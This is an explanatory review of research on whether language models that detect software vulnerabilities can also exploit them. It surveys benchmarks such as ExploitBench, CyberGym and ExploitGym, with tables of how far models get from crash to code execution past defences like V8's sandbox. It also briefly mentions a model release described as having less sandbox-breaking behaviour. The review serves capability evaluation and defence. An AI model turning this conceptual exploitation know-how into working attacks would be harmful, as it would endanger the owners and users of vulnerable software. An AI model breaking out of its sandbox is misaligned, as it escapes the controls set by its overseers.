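# Whether language models that are good at finding software vulnerabilities are also good at exploiting them

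## What detection and exploitation are, and three ways they could go together

Some mistakes in software let an outsider do things that the software's owner never meant to allow. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT, can now find many of these mistakes, and the strongest models can also write attacks that use them. Researchers often test the two abilities separately. There are several versions of the question of whether models that do well on one kind of test also do well on the other, and the same set of scores can support a yes to one version and a no to another.

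### One flaw, from discovery to patch

A vulnerability is a flaw that matters for security. The entry *vulnerability* in the glossary of NIST, the US government's standards institute, lists more than a dozen official definitions. Most describe a weakness that someone could exploit or trigger, but one requires only a software mistake that causes unintended behaviour. Under that looser definition, a model can correctly identify a vulnerability that nobody could ever exploit.

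A hypothetical program sells tickets for a small theatre. It reserves space in memory for a name of 32 characters, then copies in whatever name a customer sends over the internet, without checking the length. If the name has 50 characters, the last 18 overwrite whatever the program stores next to that space. MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses lists this old and well-known type of flaw as *CWE-120*, "classic buffer overflow". Such overflows generally crash the program, and attackers can often use them to do worse.

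Vulnerability detection means finding a flaw in code, or correctly classifying code as flawed, without having to attack it. A model reading the theatre's code has to find where the name is copied, establish that the name can come from a stranger on the internet, and check that no code in between limits its length. If an earlier step cuts every name to 32 characters, the copy is harmless, and a model that reports it has produced a false positive. Detection can also be partly correct. In *How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection* (2026), a test on 100 cases from the Linux kernel, models could find the right code but still get the type of flaw wrong.

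A proof of concept (PoC) is an input that shows the flaw is real. Here it would be a ticket order with an overlong name that makes the program crash. To produce a PoC, a model must get the order past every other check the program makes before it copies the name. The crash itself gives the attacker no control over anything.

Exploit generation goes further than detection, because the model must also write code or input that uses the flaw to gain something the system should forbid, such as other customers' card details. To do this, it must work out what sits next to the reserved space, what the program will later do with it, and how to give an overrun a chosen effect instead of a random one. Attackers usually work in stages. Each stage yields an exploit primitive, a controlled partial ability such as reading memory that should be off limits. Enough primitives together can lead to arbitrary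 code execution, where the attacker runs code of their choice on the target. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) orders the stages from reaching the faulty code, through a crash and various primitives, to full control.

Defences can prevent an attacker who can crash a program from taking control of it. MITRE lists several: a compiler can add a check value beside the reserved space and code that stops the program if the value changes, an operating system can randomise where things are stored in memory, and a processor can prevent anything stored as data from running. None of these gives complete protection. But with the check value in place, the overlong name may still stop the theatre's program without giving the attacker anything else, in which case the PoC works but the exploit for the same flaw fails.

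The patch is the change that removes the flaw, in this case a line that checks the length before the copy. Patches also help attackers, because they show where the flaw was. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that people can sometimes build an exploit from a patch or a public report alone.

*Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (Dullien, 2017) gives an exact account of where a flaw ends and an exploit begins. It treats a program as an imitation of an ideal machine that has only the states its developer intended. A vulnerability is a way to push the real program into a "weird state", one that doesn't correspond to any state of the ideal machine. The program keeps running its ordinary steps from there, and each further input changes the weird state in some regular way, so inputs act as instructions for a computer nobody designed. An exploit is a program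 for that computer, and it succeeds when it breaks a security rule of the intended machine. In these terms, detecting the theatre's flaw means recognizing that the software can be pushed into a weird state, and a PoC pushes it there. Exploiting the flaw also requires writing a working program for the unintended computer, while discovering how its instructions work.

### Models, scaffolds and what the model knows at the start

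A language model by itself takes in text and puts out text. To search a large program or try out an input, it needs a scaffold (some papers call this a harness), which is software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act, look at the result and act again. Most benchmarks score a configuration, meaning one model with one scaffold and one setting of reasoning effort, which is roughly how much working-out the model does before it answers. Model and scaffold names are easy to confuse, since GPT-5.3-Codex is a model and Codex CLI is a scaffold. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) tested 26 configurations on detection, but these used far fewer than 26 models, from four model families, with three scaffolds.

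The scaffold can determine whether a model succeeds. Lee and Brumley ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in a plain scaffold that was the same for every model, and it reached arbitrary code execution on none of their bugs. In OpenAI's own command-line tool, it did so on one. Scores like these reflect both the model and its scaffold, which limits what they show about the model alone.

Tests also differ in how much information the model gets about the flaw. In a zero-day setting it gets none and must find the flaw itself. In a one-day setting it gets a description of the flaw or the patch that fixes it. *CVE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on web applications, has both settings, and its one-day version provides the short description from the US government's public database of vulnerabilities. Lee and Brumley use a generous one-day setting that includes both a description and the patch, but no working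 PoC.

A zero-day exploit score partly measures detection, because the model has to find the flaw before it can exploit it. A model that fails may have missed the flaw or found it and been unable to exploit it, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. Some correlation between detection and zero-day exploitation is therefore built into the measure. A one-day score leaves out most of the search, so it is a better measure of exploit generation as a separate skill.

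### Three meanings of "the skills co-occur"

The claim that the two skills go together can mean any of these:

1. Across models: models that rank high on detection also rank high on exploit generation.
2. Across generations: both scores rise from one generation of models to the next.
3. Bug by bug: a model that finds a given bug can also exploit that bug.

Detection and exploitation are easy to confuse, but a model can be good at one without being good at the other. The numbers below are invented. One company makes Heron 1 and the newer Heron 2, another makes Plover 1 and the newer Plover 2, and all four models are tested on the same 100 bugs. They see only the code in the detection test but get a description of each bug in the exploit test, so a model can exploit a bug that it failed to find.

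| Model | Bugs found | Bugs exploited | Bugs both found and exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron 1 | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| Heron 2 | 70 | 20 | 14 |
| Plover 1 | 30 | 25 | 24 |
| Plover 2 | 50 | 45 | 43 |

Each company's newer model beats its older one at both detection and exploitation, but models that rank higher at detection don't tend to rank higher at exploitation. Heron 2 is the best at detection and third at exploitation, while Plover 1 is the worst at detection and second at exploitation. The rank correlation, which runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones, is exactly zero.

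Whether a model is more likely to exploit the bugs it finds than the ones it misses depends on the company that made it. Plover 2 exploited 43 of the 50 bugs it found and only 2 of the 50 it missed. Heron 2 exploited 14 of the 70 it found and 6 of the 30 it missed, which is 20% of each group, so finding a bug doesn't predict whether Heron 2 can exploit it. The total scores for detection and exploitation don't show this difference, so measuring it requires running both tests on the same bugs and reporting the results for each bug.

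The bug-by-bug version has a further difficulty with real software, because some bugs can't be exploited. Dullien writes two versions of a small program that stores secrets under passwords, then imagines an attacker who can flip any single bit of the program's main memory at any moment. If the program keeps its records in a linked list (each record holds the address of the next), the attacker can steal someone else's secret. Dullien proves that the same kind of corruption gives the attacker no real advantage if the program keeps its records in a plain array.

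A model that finds a harmless flaw but writes no exploit for it has not failed. Experts cannot reliably remove such bugs from a test beforehand because, as Dullien also points out, they routinely misjudge which bugs are harmless. Large parts of the field believed that certain bugs in the Sendmail mail server and the Apache web server were useless to attackers, until someone exploited them. Bugs that somebody has already exploited are therefore a safer choice for a test.

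### Reasons to expect co-occurrence, and reasons to doubt it

Detection and exploitation might go together because both require understanding how code behaves when it meets input its author did not plan for. To see that the theatre's copy is dangerous, a model has to follow a name from the network into memory, and to exploit the copy it has to follow the same path further. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on removing hazardous knowledge from models, assumes that defensive work such as checking patches shares its foundations with automated zero-day exploitation. This assumption is plausible, but the paper did not measure it.

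Skill at exploitation can also improve detection, because a working exploit is about the best evidence that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats discovery and exploit development as separate capabilities, but it partly credits the low number of false positives from Anthropic's Mythos Preview to the model's skill at writing exploits.

At least one model has both skills. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes an unreleased model that found critical flaws in widely used software, including browsers and operating systems, and built multi-step attacks from them. The five attacks presented in the post are strong evidence of what one model can do, but weak evidence of co-occurrence, which also depends on the flaws a model finds but can't exploit and on the models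 that have only one of the skills.

The case against the two skills going together is that each task requires more than the part they share. Exploitation adds a long series of stages, all of which must work despite defences designed to stop them. Lee and Brumley argue that each step up their ladder demands different reasoning and technical skill, and their results fit that. They tested models on 41 known bugs in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The eight publicly available models reached the faulty code for almost every bug and often caused a crash, but only GPT-5.5 achieved arbitrary code execution, and on only one bug. Mythos Preview, which was not public, achieved it on 18. By May 2026, then, one model had crossed much of the wide gap between crashing V8 and controlling it. Every model had the patch, so the experiment showed a gap between a PoC and an exploit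 but didn't test detection.

Detection also requires a model to search for flaws and reject false alarms. Most code in a large program is fine, and the model has to find the few flawed lines without reporting hundreds of sound ones. An exploit writer in a one-day setting can skip both tasks. Many detection tests don't measure whether a model rejects false alarms, because they score only recall, the share of known flaws that it reports. A model that flagged every copy operation in the theatre's program would have perfect recall on our example flaw but be of little use. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring has this weakness.

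The study by Peng and colleagues is nonetheless the most direct evidence here of a split between detection and exploitation, because it tests both skills on the same real incidents. It covers smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that often hold money. The original EVMBench, a benchmark from OpenAI and two partners, had reported that the best configurations detected 45.6% of flaws and exploited 72.2% of a selected subset, and concluded that finding flaws was the main bottleneck. Peng and colleagues collected 22 real thefts that happened after the release of every model they tested. The best configuration detected 65% of the flaws, but none of the 110 attempts at a full exploit succeeded.

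A thief had already exploited each of these bugs, so the models didn't score zero because the bugs were unexploitable. The strictness of the test may explain part of the result, since the models got no hints and an exploit counted only if it ended in a net profit. The result is strong evidence against bug-by-bug co-occurrence in the models of early 2026. It doesn't show whether the better detectors were also the better exploiters, because every model scored zero.

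The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they mainly support different predictions. Detection and exploitation both require understanding code, which is a reason to expect scores on both to rise as models improve, and perhaps to expect models to rank similarly on both. Exploitation also requires building a working exploit, which is a reason to doubt that a model that finds a bug can exploit it.

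Whether the two skills go together affects whether anyone can restrict one without losing the other. Developers can restrict access even when a single model has both skills. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Anthropic's public Fable 5.2 blocks exploit generation, while organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with looser safeguards. Anthropic has said that it does not seek to block all vulnerability finding in the earlier Fable 5. Restricting training data, the approach behind *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), is harder. If both skills depend on the same knowledge of code, a filter strong enough to remove exploitation would also remove much of the model's detection ability.

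## Choosing a test of vulnerability detection

The choice of detection test affects how well a model scores, and sometimes which model scores best. Tests range from a yes-or-no question about twenty lines of code to twelve hours of work on a large program. Researchers use three main kinds. In the first, the model labels a single function (a named block of code) as vulnerable or safe. In the second, it audits a repository (a project's full source code) and describes the flaws it finds. In the third, it searches a program freely and proves that it has found flaws by making the program crash.

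### Labelling one function

Test makers usually take functions from patches, labeling the version before the fix as vulnerable and the version after it as safe. This takes little effort, so the datasets are large, but many labels are wrong, partly because security patches often change functions that weren't vulnerable. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that several earlier studies relied on datasets in which only 20% to 71% of the labels were correct.

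Bad detectors can also do well on simple scores. Only 6% of the functions in BigVul, a popular dataset, are vulnerable. In *From Lab to Reality*, Lu and Lagaisse (2025) trained an older kind of detector on BigVul, and it reached 94% accuracy while finding almost none of the flaws. Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) had the opposite problem in *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, where they tested four models on 509 vulnerable functions and no safe ones. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.978 out of 1 on the C code, but a program that printed "vulnerable" every time would have scored 1.

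Pairwise scoring closes both loopholes. The model sees the vulnerable and the patched version of each function separately, and it gets credit only if it flags the first and clears the second:

pairwise accuracy = (pairs with both versions labelled correctly) ÷ (all pairs)

Suppose a test has 100 pairs, one of which is the theatre's name-copying function with and without the length check. Four invented models would score as follows.

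| Model | Recall | Patched versions wrongly flagged | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Flags nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Flips a coin each time | 50% | 50% | about 25% |
| Notices most patches | 80% | 30% | 50% to 70% |

The model that flags everything catches all 100 flaws, but it also flags all 100 patched versions, so it gets no pairs right. The last model gets between 50 and 70 pairs right, depending on where its errors fall. It flags 80 vulnerable versions, and at most 30 of those have a patched twin that it also flagged, which leaves at least 50 correct pairs. It can't get more than 70 because it clears only 70 patched versions.

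In Lu and Lagaisse's December 2025 study, one detector flagged every vulnerable function and got no pair right, as in the first row. The study used 263 pairs from flaws in Linux and Chromium that became public from May 2025 onwards. It also tested four off-the-shelf language models, and the best reached 5.75% pairwise accuracy, which is worse than random guessing. Most likely, the models often gave the same answer for both versions of a function, as they would if they reacted to the general look of the code and missed the fix.

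These were fairly small open-weight models (anyone can download and run them), released between June 2024 and April 2025, and they had to answer briefly from one function at a time, so the result is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. *Revisiting Vul-RAG* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and Heer, 2026) gave open-weight models notes on similar past flaws and still found a plateau at about 30%, but those models were mostly small too.

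*Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (Trad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for stronger models on 526 functions, about half of them vulnerable. The safe functions were a random sample, not patched versions of the vulnerable ones, which should make the test easier.

| Model | Accuracy | Recall | Safe functions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
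| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.9% | 95.1% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.1% | 53.8% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.3% | 71.1% | 28.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.5 have almost the same accuracy, but Gemini flags most of the code it is given as vulnerable, while GPT-5.5 flags less. Gemini has the highest recall of the three models and the most false positives, and GPT-5.5 has the lowest recall and the fewest false positives. Any correlation between detection and exploitation will therefore depend on which metric is used for detection.

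False positives matter even more in real code, where flaws are rare. About 2% of the functions in Lu and Lagaisse's test were vulnerable, even though the functions came from files already known to contain a flaw. If DeepSeek V4 Pro performed at the rates in the table on 10,000 such functions, it would find 142 of the 200 flaws and raise about 2,800 false alarms. Only about one flag in twenty would be real, so whoever read its reports would still have to do most of the work of separating vulnerable code from safe code.

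### Whether missing context explains the low scores

Li and colleagues blame the tests for much of the poor performance. One of their examples is a function that enlarges a block of memory and then appends text to it. The original version stored the length in a variable that was too small for long messages, and the patch used a larger one. GPT-4o reasonably flagged the patched version because it still calls a helper function to get the memory and never checks whether the helper succeeded. But the helper, whose code GPT-4o couldn't see, shuts the program down if it can't get the memory, so the missing check isn't dangerous. A human expert shown only the patched function could not have known this either.

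When Li and colleagues supplied such surrounding code for 2,000 pairs, the best of 13 models, DeepSeek-R1, reached 67% accuracy, and models wrongly flagged only about 10% of patched code. Lira and colleagues found that context didn't consistently help and sometimes hurt. GPT-4.1 Mini recognised 74% of the vulnerable functions when given them alone and 54% when also given the functions they called, though Claude Haiku 4.5's rate hardly changed.

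The two results only partly conflict. In Li and colleagues' example, missing context makes safe code look dangerous. Lira and colleagues tested no safe code, so they could measure the harm from extra context but not whether it prevents this mistake. However, Li and colleagues changed the scoring as well as the input, by having a judge model consider only the known flaw, and some of the improvement may come from that. Missing context probably explains a large share of the false alarms on patched code, but it can't explain every error, since DeepSeek-R1 was still wrong about a third of the time with context.

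A deeper problem with function-level labels, according to Niklas Risse and others, is that they are ill-posed, because whether a function is vulnerable usually depends on the code that calls it (cited in Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*). For example, the code of the theatre's copying function is the same whether or not an earlier step makes it safe by shortening the names.

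### AISLE's isolated-code test

The best-known function test of 2026 used a 17-year-old buffer overflow in the FreeBSD operating system, one of several flaws found by Mythos Preview that Anthropic showcased when it announced the model in April. AISLE, a company that runs its own AI system for finding and patching flaws, tried the showcased flaws on cheaper models. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Fort, describes how the company cut out the one function that contained the FreeBSD overflow, added a note on where the function's data came from, and asked eight models to assess its security. All eight recognised the overflow. Most were small and open-weight, and the smallest uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. Fort concluded that much of the ability to discover flaws is already widely available, and that the system around a model matters more than the model.

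Isolating the code removes the search from the test. Mythos Preview had to find this function in an entire operating system, while the eight models were given it along with a question that hinted at a problem. A model that flags everything would also have passed, which is the problem in the first row of the earlier table.

AISLE's own data can test that second worry. After a reader noticed that one of the models also reported a flaw in the patched function, AISLE ran both versions through the models again, and Fort added the results to the post. Six models completed three runs on each version. They caught the overflow every time, but did much worse on the fix:

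| Model | Overflow found | Patched version cleared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

If each run counts as a pair, the models got 6 of 18 right, or 33%, where random guessing would get about 25%. Half of them behaved exactly like a model that flags everything. Several invented a false reason why the new length check could be bypassed. GPT-OSS-120b did tell the two versions apart, which is evidence that a cheap model can recognise this flaw, though only from a single function.

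A model's result on one function is a poor predictor of its result on another. GPT-OSS-120b fully reconstructed another showcased flaw, a 27-year-old OpenBSD bug that depends on numbers wrapping around, but Qwen3 32B, which was second best on the FreeBSD pair, labeled the same code robust.

Fort replies that a good scaffold does the narrowing. It gives the model small pieces of code with the right context, as AISLE's and Anthropic's both do, and a later triage stage removes the false alarms. Fort also says that the scores are an upper bound on what these models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. The reply is reasonable advice for someone building a scanner, but it leaves the search and the rejection of false alarms to the software around the model. AISLE showed only that the models themselves can recognise a fairly simple overflow when someone points them to it.

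### Auditing a repository

In an audit, the model has to find the flaws itself. It gets the project's code and tools for reading it, but no description of a flaw, and writes a report. A judge, usually another model, compares the report with a list of known flaws. The score is recall, the share of those flaws that the report identifies. EVMbench's detection task is an audit of this kind, and Peng and colleagues built their study on it.

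SecPRBench, a careful recent benchmark by Yang and colleagues, contains 265 real code changes that each introduced a flaw into a large project such as Firefox, OpenSSL or V8. The model reviews each change with access to the whole repository. To get credit for a finding, it must explain what triggers the flaw, which operation becomes unsafe and which security condition this violates. Eight models scored between 32.5% and 78.1%, with Grok 4.6, GPT-6 sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 in a statistical tie at the top.

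In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in the right file but got the cause wrong. One flaw in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, left a stored path pointing into memory that the program had already freed. All eight models reported a problem in that file, but four reported that the program had failed to free the memory. A yes-or-no label would have counted such answers as successes. *VulContextBench* (2026) found a related failure in seven models, which usually opened the security-critical code while exploring but often left it out of their final evidence.

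SecPRBench used Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, though it was also one of the models tested. This seems to have done little harm, since using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge changed only seven of Opus 5.5's 265 verdicts.

The test is weakest on false positives. Each task has a repaired version, and the judge never ruled that a model had found the original flaw there. This result doesn't measure false positives, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, because the judge has to reject any finding about a flaw that is no longer in the code. The count would be zero even if a model repeated its old report word for word. A better sign is that when a model's only finding on the flawed version was correct, it reported nothing on the repaired version almost half the time, compared with about one time in six when the finding was wrong.

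A code change also tells the model roughly where to look. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested models without that hint. They got a whole repository and a general description of one type of weakness, and had to name the files that contained it. The best of 27 models scored 0.229 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines recall with precision (the share of named files that were right). In 38.4% of the 500 tasks, no model located the flaw. The test was harsh in some ways, because models could run only 15 commands and got credit only for naming files that the patch changed, even if they found a different flaw of the same type. Even so, the low scores suggest that AISLE's test left out much of the difficulty of finding vulnerabilities.

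Finding a flaw is hard even for a model that has been given a description of it. *VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the public advisory for each flaw, and the best configuration located only 7 of the 31 hardest. To locate a flaw, a model had to identify both the point where an attacker's input enters and the operation that the input corrupts, each to within five lines.

All these audits depend on a list of known flaws, and nobody has a complete list for any large program. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) argues that this biases recall, because a model gets no credit for finding a genuine flaw that isn't on the list. For example, the bug-finding system *Code-Augur* (2026) found many more bugs than its competitors on two benchmarks, and the vast majority of the extra ones were on neither benchmark's list. Audits rarely report precision because an unlisted finding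 may be either a false alarm or a new discovery. *CWE-bench* (2026) partly solves this problem by inserting flaws into real repositories. The testers know every flaw they inserted, but the host code can still have flaws of its own.

### Open-ended search

One can also drop the list, let a model report whatever it finds, and have people who know the code check each report. This is roughly what happened in May 2026, when someone with access to Mythos Preview used it to scan curl. The model's report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), a post by curl's lead developer on daniel.haxx.se, says that the project's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability, judged another "just a bug", and found the other three to be false positives. (Epoch AI counts all four that the team rejected as false positives.) The report also described about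 twenty bugs, with barely any false positives among them. Mythos Preview was evidently good at identifying bugs but less good at judging which ones mattered for security.

The developer of curl saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was more advanced at finding issues than earlier AI tools. Epoch AI goes further, concluding that earlier tools seem to have already found everything Mythos Preview would have found. This is possible, since those tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months. But a low count also depends on how many bugs are left and how hard anyone looked, and this was one scan of one heavily checked program. Outside researchers reported more suspected problems while the developer was writing the post. A fair comparison would run the older and newer models on the same version of the code with the same budget.

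Detection is easier to check when a model has to supply an input that crashes the program, because anyone can run the input and see the result. In their longest test, Shi and colleagues ran five models on 11 programs for 12 hours each. The models started from inputs that a fuzzer, a tool that bombards a program with altered inputs, had collected over 72 hours, so the easy parts of each program were already covered. The researchers then confirmed the bugs by hand, accepting hangs and other misbehaviour as well as crashes. The five models found 7, 5, 4, 2 and 0 bugs, for a total of 13 after removing duplicates.

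A high count here is strong evidence of real discoveries, but the numbers are too small for a reliable ranking. A test that accepts only crashes also leaves out flaws such as a missing permission check, which can let in unauthorized users while the program runs normally. In Yang and colleagues' audit, models found about half of the logic errors and nearly three quarters of the memory flaws, so such a test may exclude the type that is harder for them to detect.

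The more serious problem for a comparison with exploitation is that making a program crash is a separate skill from finding the flaw. Shi and colleagues also asked models for inputs that would take execution to chosen points in a program, which were hard to reach but were not flaws. Seven models, using the same scaffold and getting feedback on their attempts, reached the right function in 75% of trials on average but met the exact condition in only 36%. A model could therefore identify a flaw correctly and still fail a crash test because it can't steer execution to the flaw. Writing an exploit also requires steering execution there, so crash-confirmed detection is bound to correlate somewhat with exploitation.

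### The test to set beside an exploitation score

In June 2026 Epoch AI wrote that the existing benchmarks of how well models find flaws in source code were all saturated, meaning that they could no longer be used to tell the best models apart. The closest alternative it named was Anthropic's private OSS-Fuzz test, in which a crash is the lowest level of success and the higher levels are exploits. Mythos 5 caused a crash 80% of the time, Mythos Preview 76.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 61.5%.

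Unsaturated benchmarks now exist. Models have a great deal of room to improve on Priyanshu and colleagues' test, from September 2026. They have less room on SecPRBench, from October, but the best model still misses more than a fifth of the 265 flaws, and 23 were found by none of the eight models tested. None of the eight belongs to Anthropic's Mythos family, however, so SecPRBench can't yet show whether the models with the clearest lead in exploitation also lead in detection.

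An audit of this kind, with no hints and a judge that accepts only findings with the right cause, is the fairest test to compare with an exploitation score. It requires the model to search for the flaw, which function labelling does not, and unlike a crash test, it doesn't require the model to trigger the flaw. It also gives a result for each flaw, so detection and exploitation can be compared bug by bug. The model should then be told about the flaw in the exploitation test, because otherwise that test will measure the search again.

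Testers who measure audit recall should also measure false alarms. They could have experts check a sample of the findings that match no known flaw, or count how often a model reports the original flaw in the repaired code. The detection and exploitation tests should use the same flaws. V8 bugs would be a practical place to start, because both SecPRBench and Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench already include them.

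## Choosing a test of exploitation

Researchers disagree about what counts as exploitation. Some count a crash, so a model could pass by sending a program a name long enough to crash it. Others require the model to run its own code on the target. Security teams also use crashes to confirm suspected flaws, so a crash test overlaps with detection, and that overlap alone will tend to make detection and exploitation scores agree. A test that requires code execution overlaps less with detection, so the scores can differ more.

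### Tests that stop at a crash

Several AI companies have reported results on CyberGym, a large test of whether models can crash programs with known flaws. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,507 past flaws from 188 software projects, all memory errors that Google's automated testing service, OSS-Fuzz, had found. In the main task, a model gets the unpatched source code and a short description of the flaw, including its type, cause and approximate location. The model must write an input that crashes the unpatched program but not the patched one. The second condition rules out most crashes caused by other flaws.

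A crash in CyberGym can be minor because its programs contain sanitizers, added checks that stop a program at its first illegal use of memory. If a program overran its reserved space by one character, a sanitizer would stop it, though the ordinary version might keep running normally. CyberGym therefore tests whether a model can reach and trigger a flaw, but not whether an attacker could gain anything by doing so.

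The description also removes most of the search for the vulnerability. CyberGym has a harder level that omits the description, which is in effect the crash-confirmed detection covered in the previous section. It also has two easier levels. The first adds the location of a known crash, and the second adds the patch as well. A CyberGym score means little unless the tester says which level it comes from.

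On CyberGym's main task, the best models in the original study succeeded about 20% of the time. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, later listed Mythos Preview at 83.1%, with an average of 71.5% across seven models. Mythos Preview therefore failed on about 250 flaws, and a few of those may have descriptions too vague to work from. CyberGym can still separate weak models from strong ones, but the top scores have little room left to rise. Anthropic seems to have stopped using it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, published in June, includes CyberGym among its cyber capability tests, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, does not.

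### The steps between a crash and control

ExploitBench, the V8 benchmark by Lee and Brumley, measures how far a model gets after the crash. It divides exploitation into 16 capabilities, called flags, and groups them into five tiers, with Tier 5 the lowest.

| Tier | Flags | What the model has shown |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | Its input runs the code that the patch changed |
| 4 | 3 | Its input sets off an error that the patched version doesn't have |
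| 3 | 4 | It controls some of V8's memory, but only inside the sandbox |
| 2 | 5 | It can read or change memory outside the sandbox, or knows where things are stored there |
| 1 | 2 | It can redirect the program, or run code of its choice |

V8's sandbox isolates the memory that holds a web page's JavaScript objects, so that a flaw in V8 doesn't expose the rest of the program. Lee and Brumley left it on, along with V8's other standard defences.

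For each of the 41 flaws, the model gets a description, the patch, V8's source code and debugging tools. It can submit any number of attempts, and after each one a program checks which capabilities the attempt demonstrated. An attempt has to work three times in a row while the memory layout changes. This rule excluded 429 submissions that relied on fixed memory addresses, which a model might have guessed or copied from an earlier run. A run lasts at most 300 turns, each made up of one round of reasoning and one use of a tool.

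The main arm of the experiment used the same plain scaffold for every model. (Two side arms, one with coaching and one with a vendor's own scaffold, didn't change the overall findings.) Each model had three runs at each flaw, and a flaw counts in the table if any run reached the tier.

| Model | Reached the code | Triggered the flaw | Control inside sandbox | Access outside sandbox | Code execution |
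|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first column is weak evidence of skill, because the patch shows where the flaw is, and some patches even include a test that triggers it. Only four of the eight public models triggered at least half of the flaws, and the weakest two triggered five and six, so Lee and Brumley overstate the results when they call triggering a crash routine for these models.

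Flaws in V8's just-in-time (JIT) compiler were the main exception. This compiler turns JavaScript into machine code while a page is running, and its flaws tend to make it produce the wrong code. Wrong code doesn't necessarily cause an immediate memory error, so there may be no crash. A model would then fail a crash test even if it had analyzed the flaw correctly.

The largest proportional drop is between gaining some control inside the sandbox and getting outside it. Together, the eight public models triggered a flaw in 135 of 328 cases and gained some control inside the sandbox in 54, but they got outside it in only 2. In one of those, GPT-5.5 could also redirect the program, one step short of code execution. Most of what separates triggering a flaw in V8 from controlling the program therefore comes well after the crash.

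The sandbox was an obstacle for Mythos Preview too, though a much smaller one. The model had some control inside the sandbox on 35 flaws and got no further on 14 of them. Lee and Brumley say that Mythos Preview shows no such boundary, but they base this on the 21 flaws where it had already got outside the sandbox, which nearly guarantees the result.

More turns alone probably wouldn't have helped the public models much. Their unsuccessful runs stopped with widely varying numbers of turns left. If the turn limit had been the main obstacle, many of those runs would have reached it.

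The choice of tier also changes how the models rank. Gemini 3.1 Pro triggered fewer flaws than GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7 but gained control inside the sandbox on more flaws than either. Kimi K2.6 triggered more flaws than GLM 5.1 but did worse at the next tier up. All eight public models score zero at code execution, so a correlation between detection and exploitation can't be calculated across them.

The ExploitBench leaderboard avoids the zeros by averaging over the tiers. Its score, which Epoch AI charts, is the average share of the 16 flags that a model earns. This shows progress among models that never reach the top tier. It can also mislead, because a model that earned every flag in the three lowest tiers on every flaw would score 9 out of 16, or 56%, without ever escaping the sandbox.

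### Starting from a crash

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) starts roughly where CyberGym's main task ends. It gives models an input that already triggers the flaw, along with the source code and a description, but by default not the patch. The model has to turn this into an attack that runs code with privileges it shouldn't have. To prove it has succeeded, the model submits a secret string, again called a flag, that the target newly generates and ordinary users can't access.

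The benchmark has 898 past flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Models got one two-hour attempt at each flaw, with optional defences such as the V8 sandbox switched off. Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful attacks with the defences on.

| Model | Exploited the intended flaw | Captured the flag by any flaw | Exploited the intended flaw, defences on |
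|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 11 | 0 |

Mythos Preview exploited only 17% of the flaws, though that was ten times as many as Opus 4.6. Every model started with an input that triggered the flaw, so the models didn't fail because they couldn't find or trigger it. However, some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave up early after deciding that a flaw was unexploitable, and nobody knows how often they were right.

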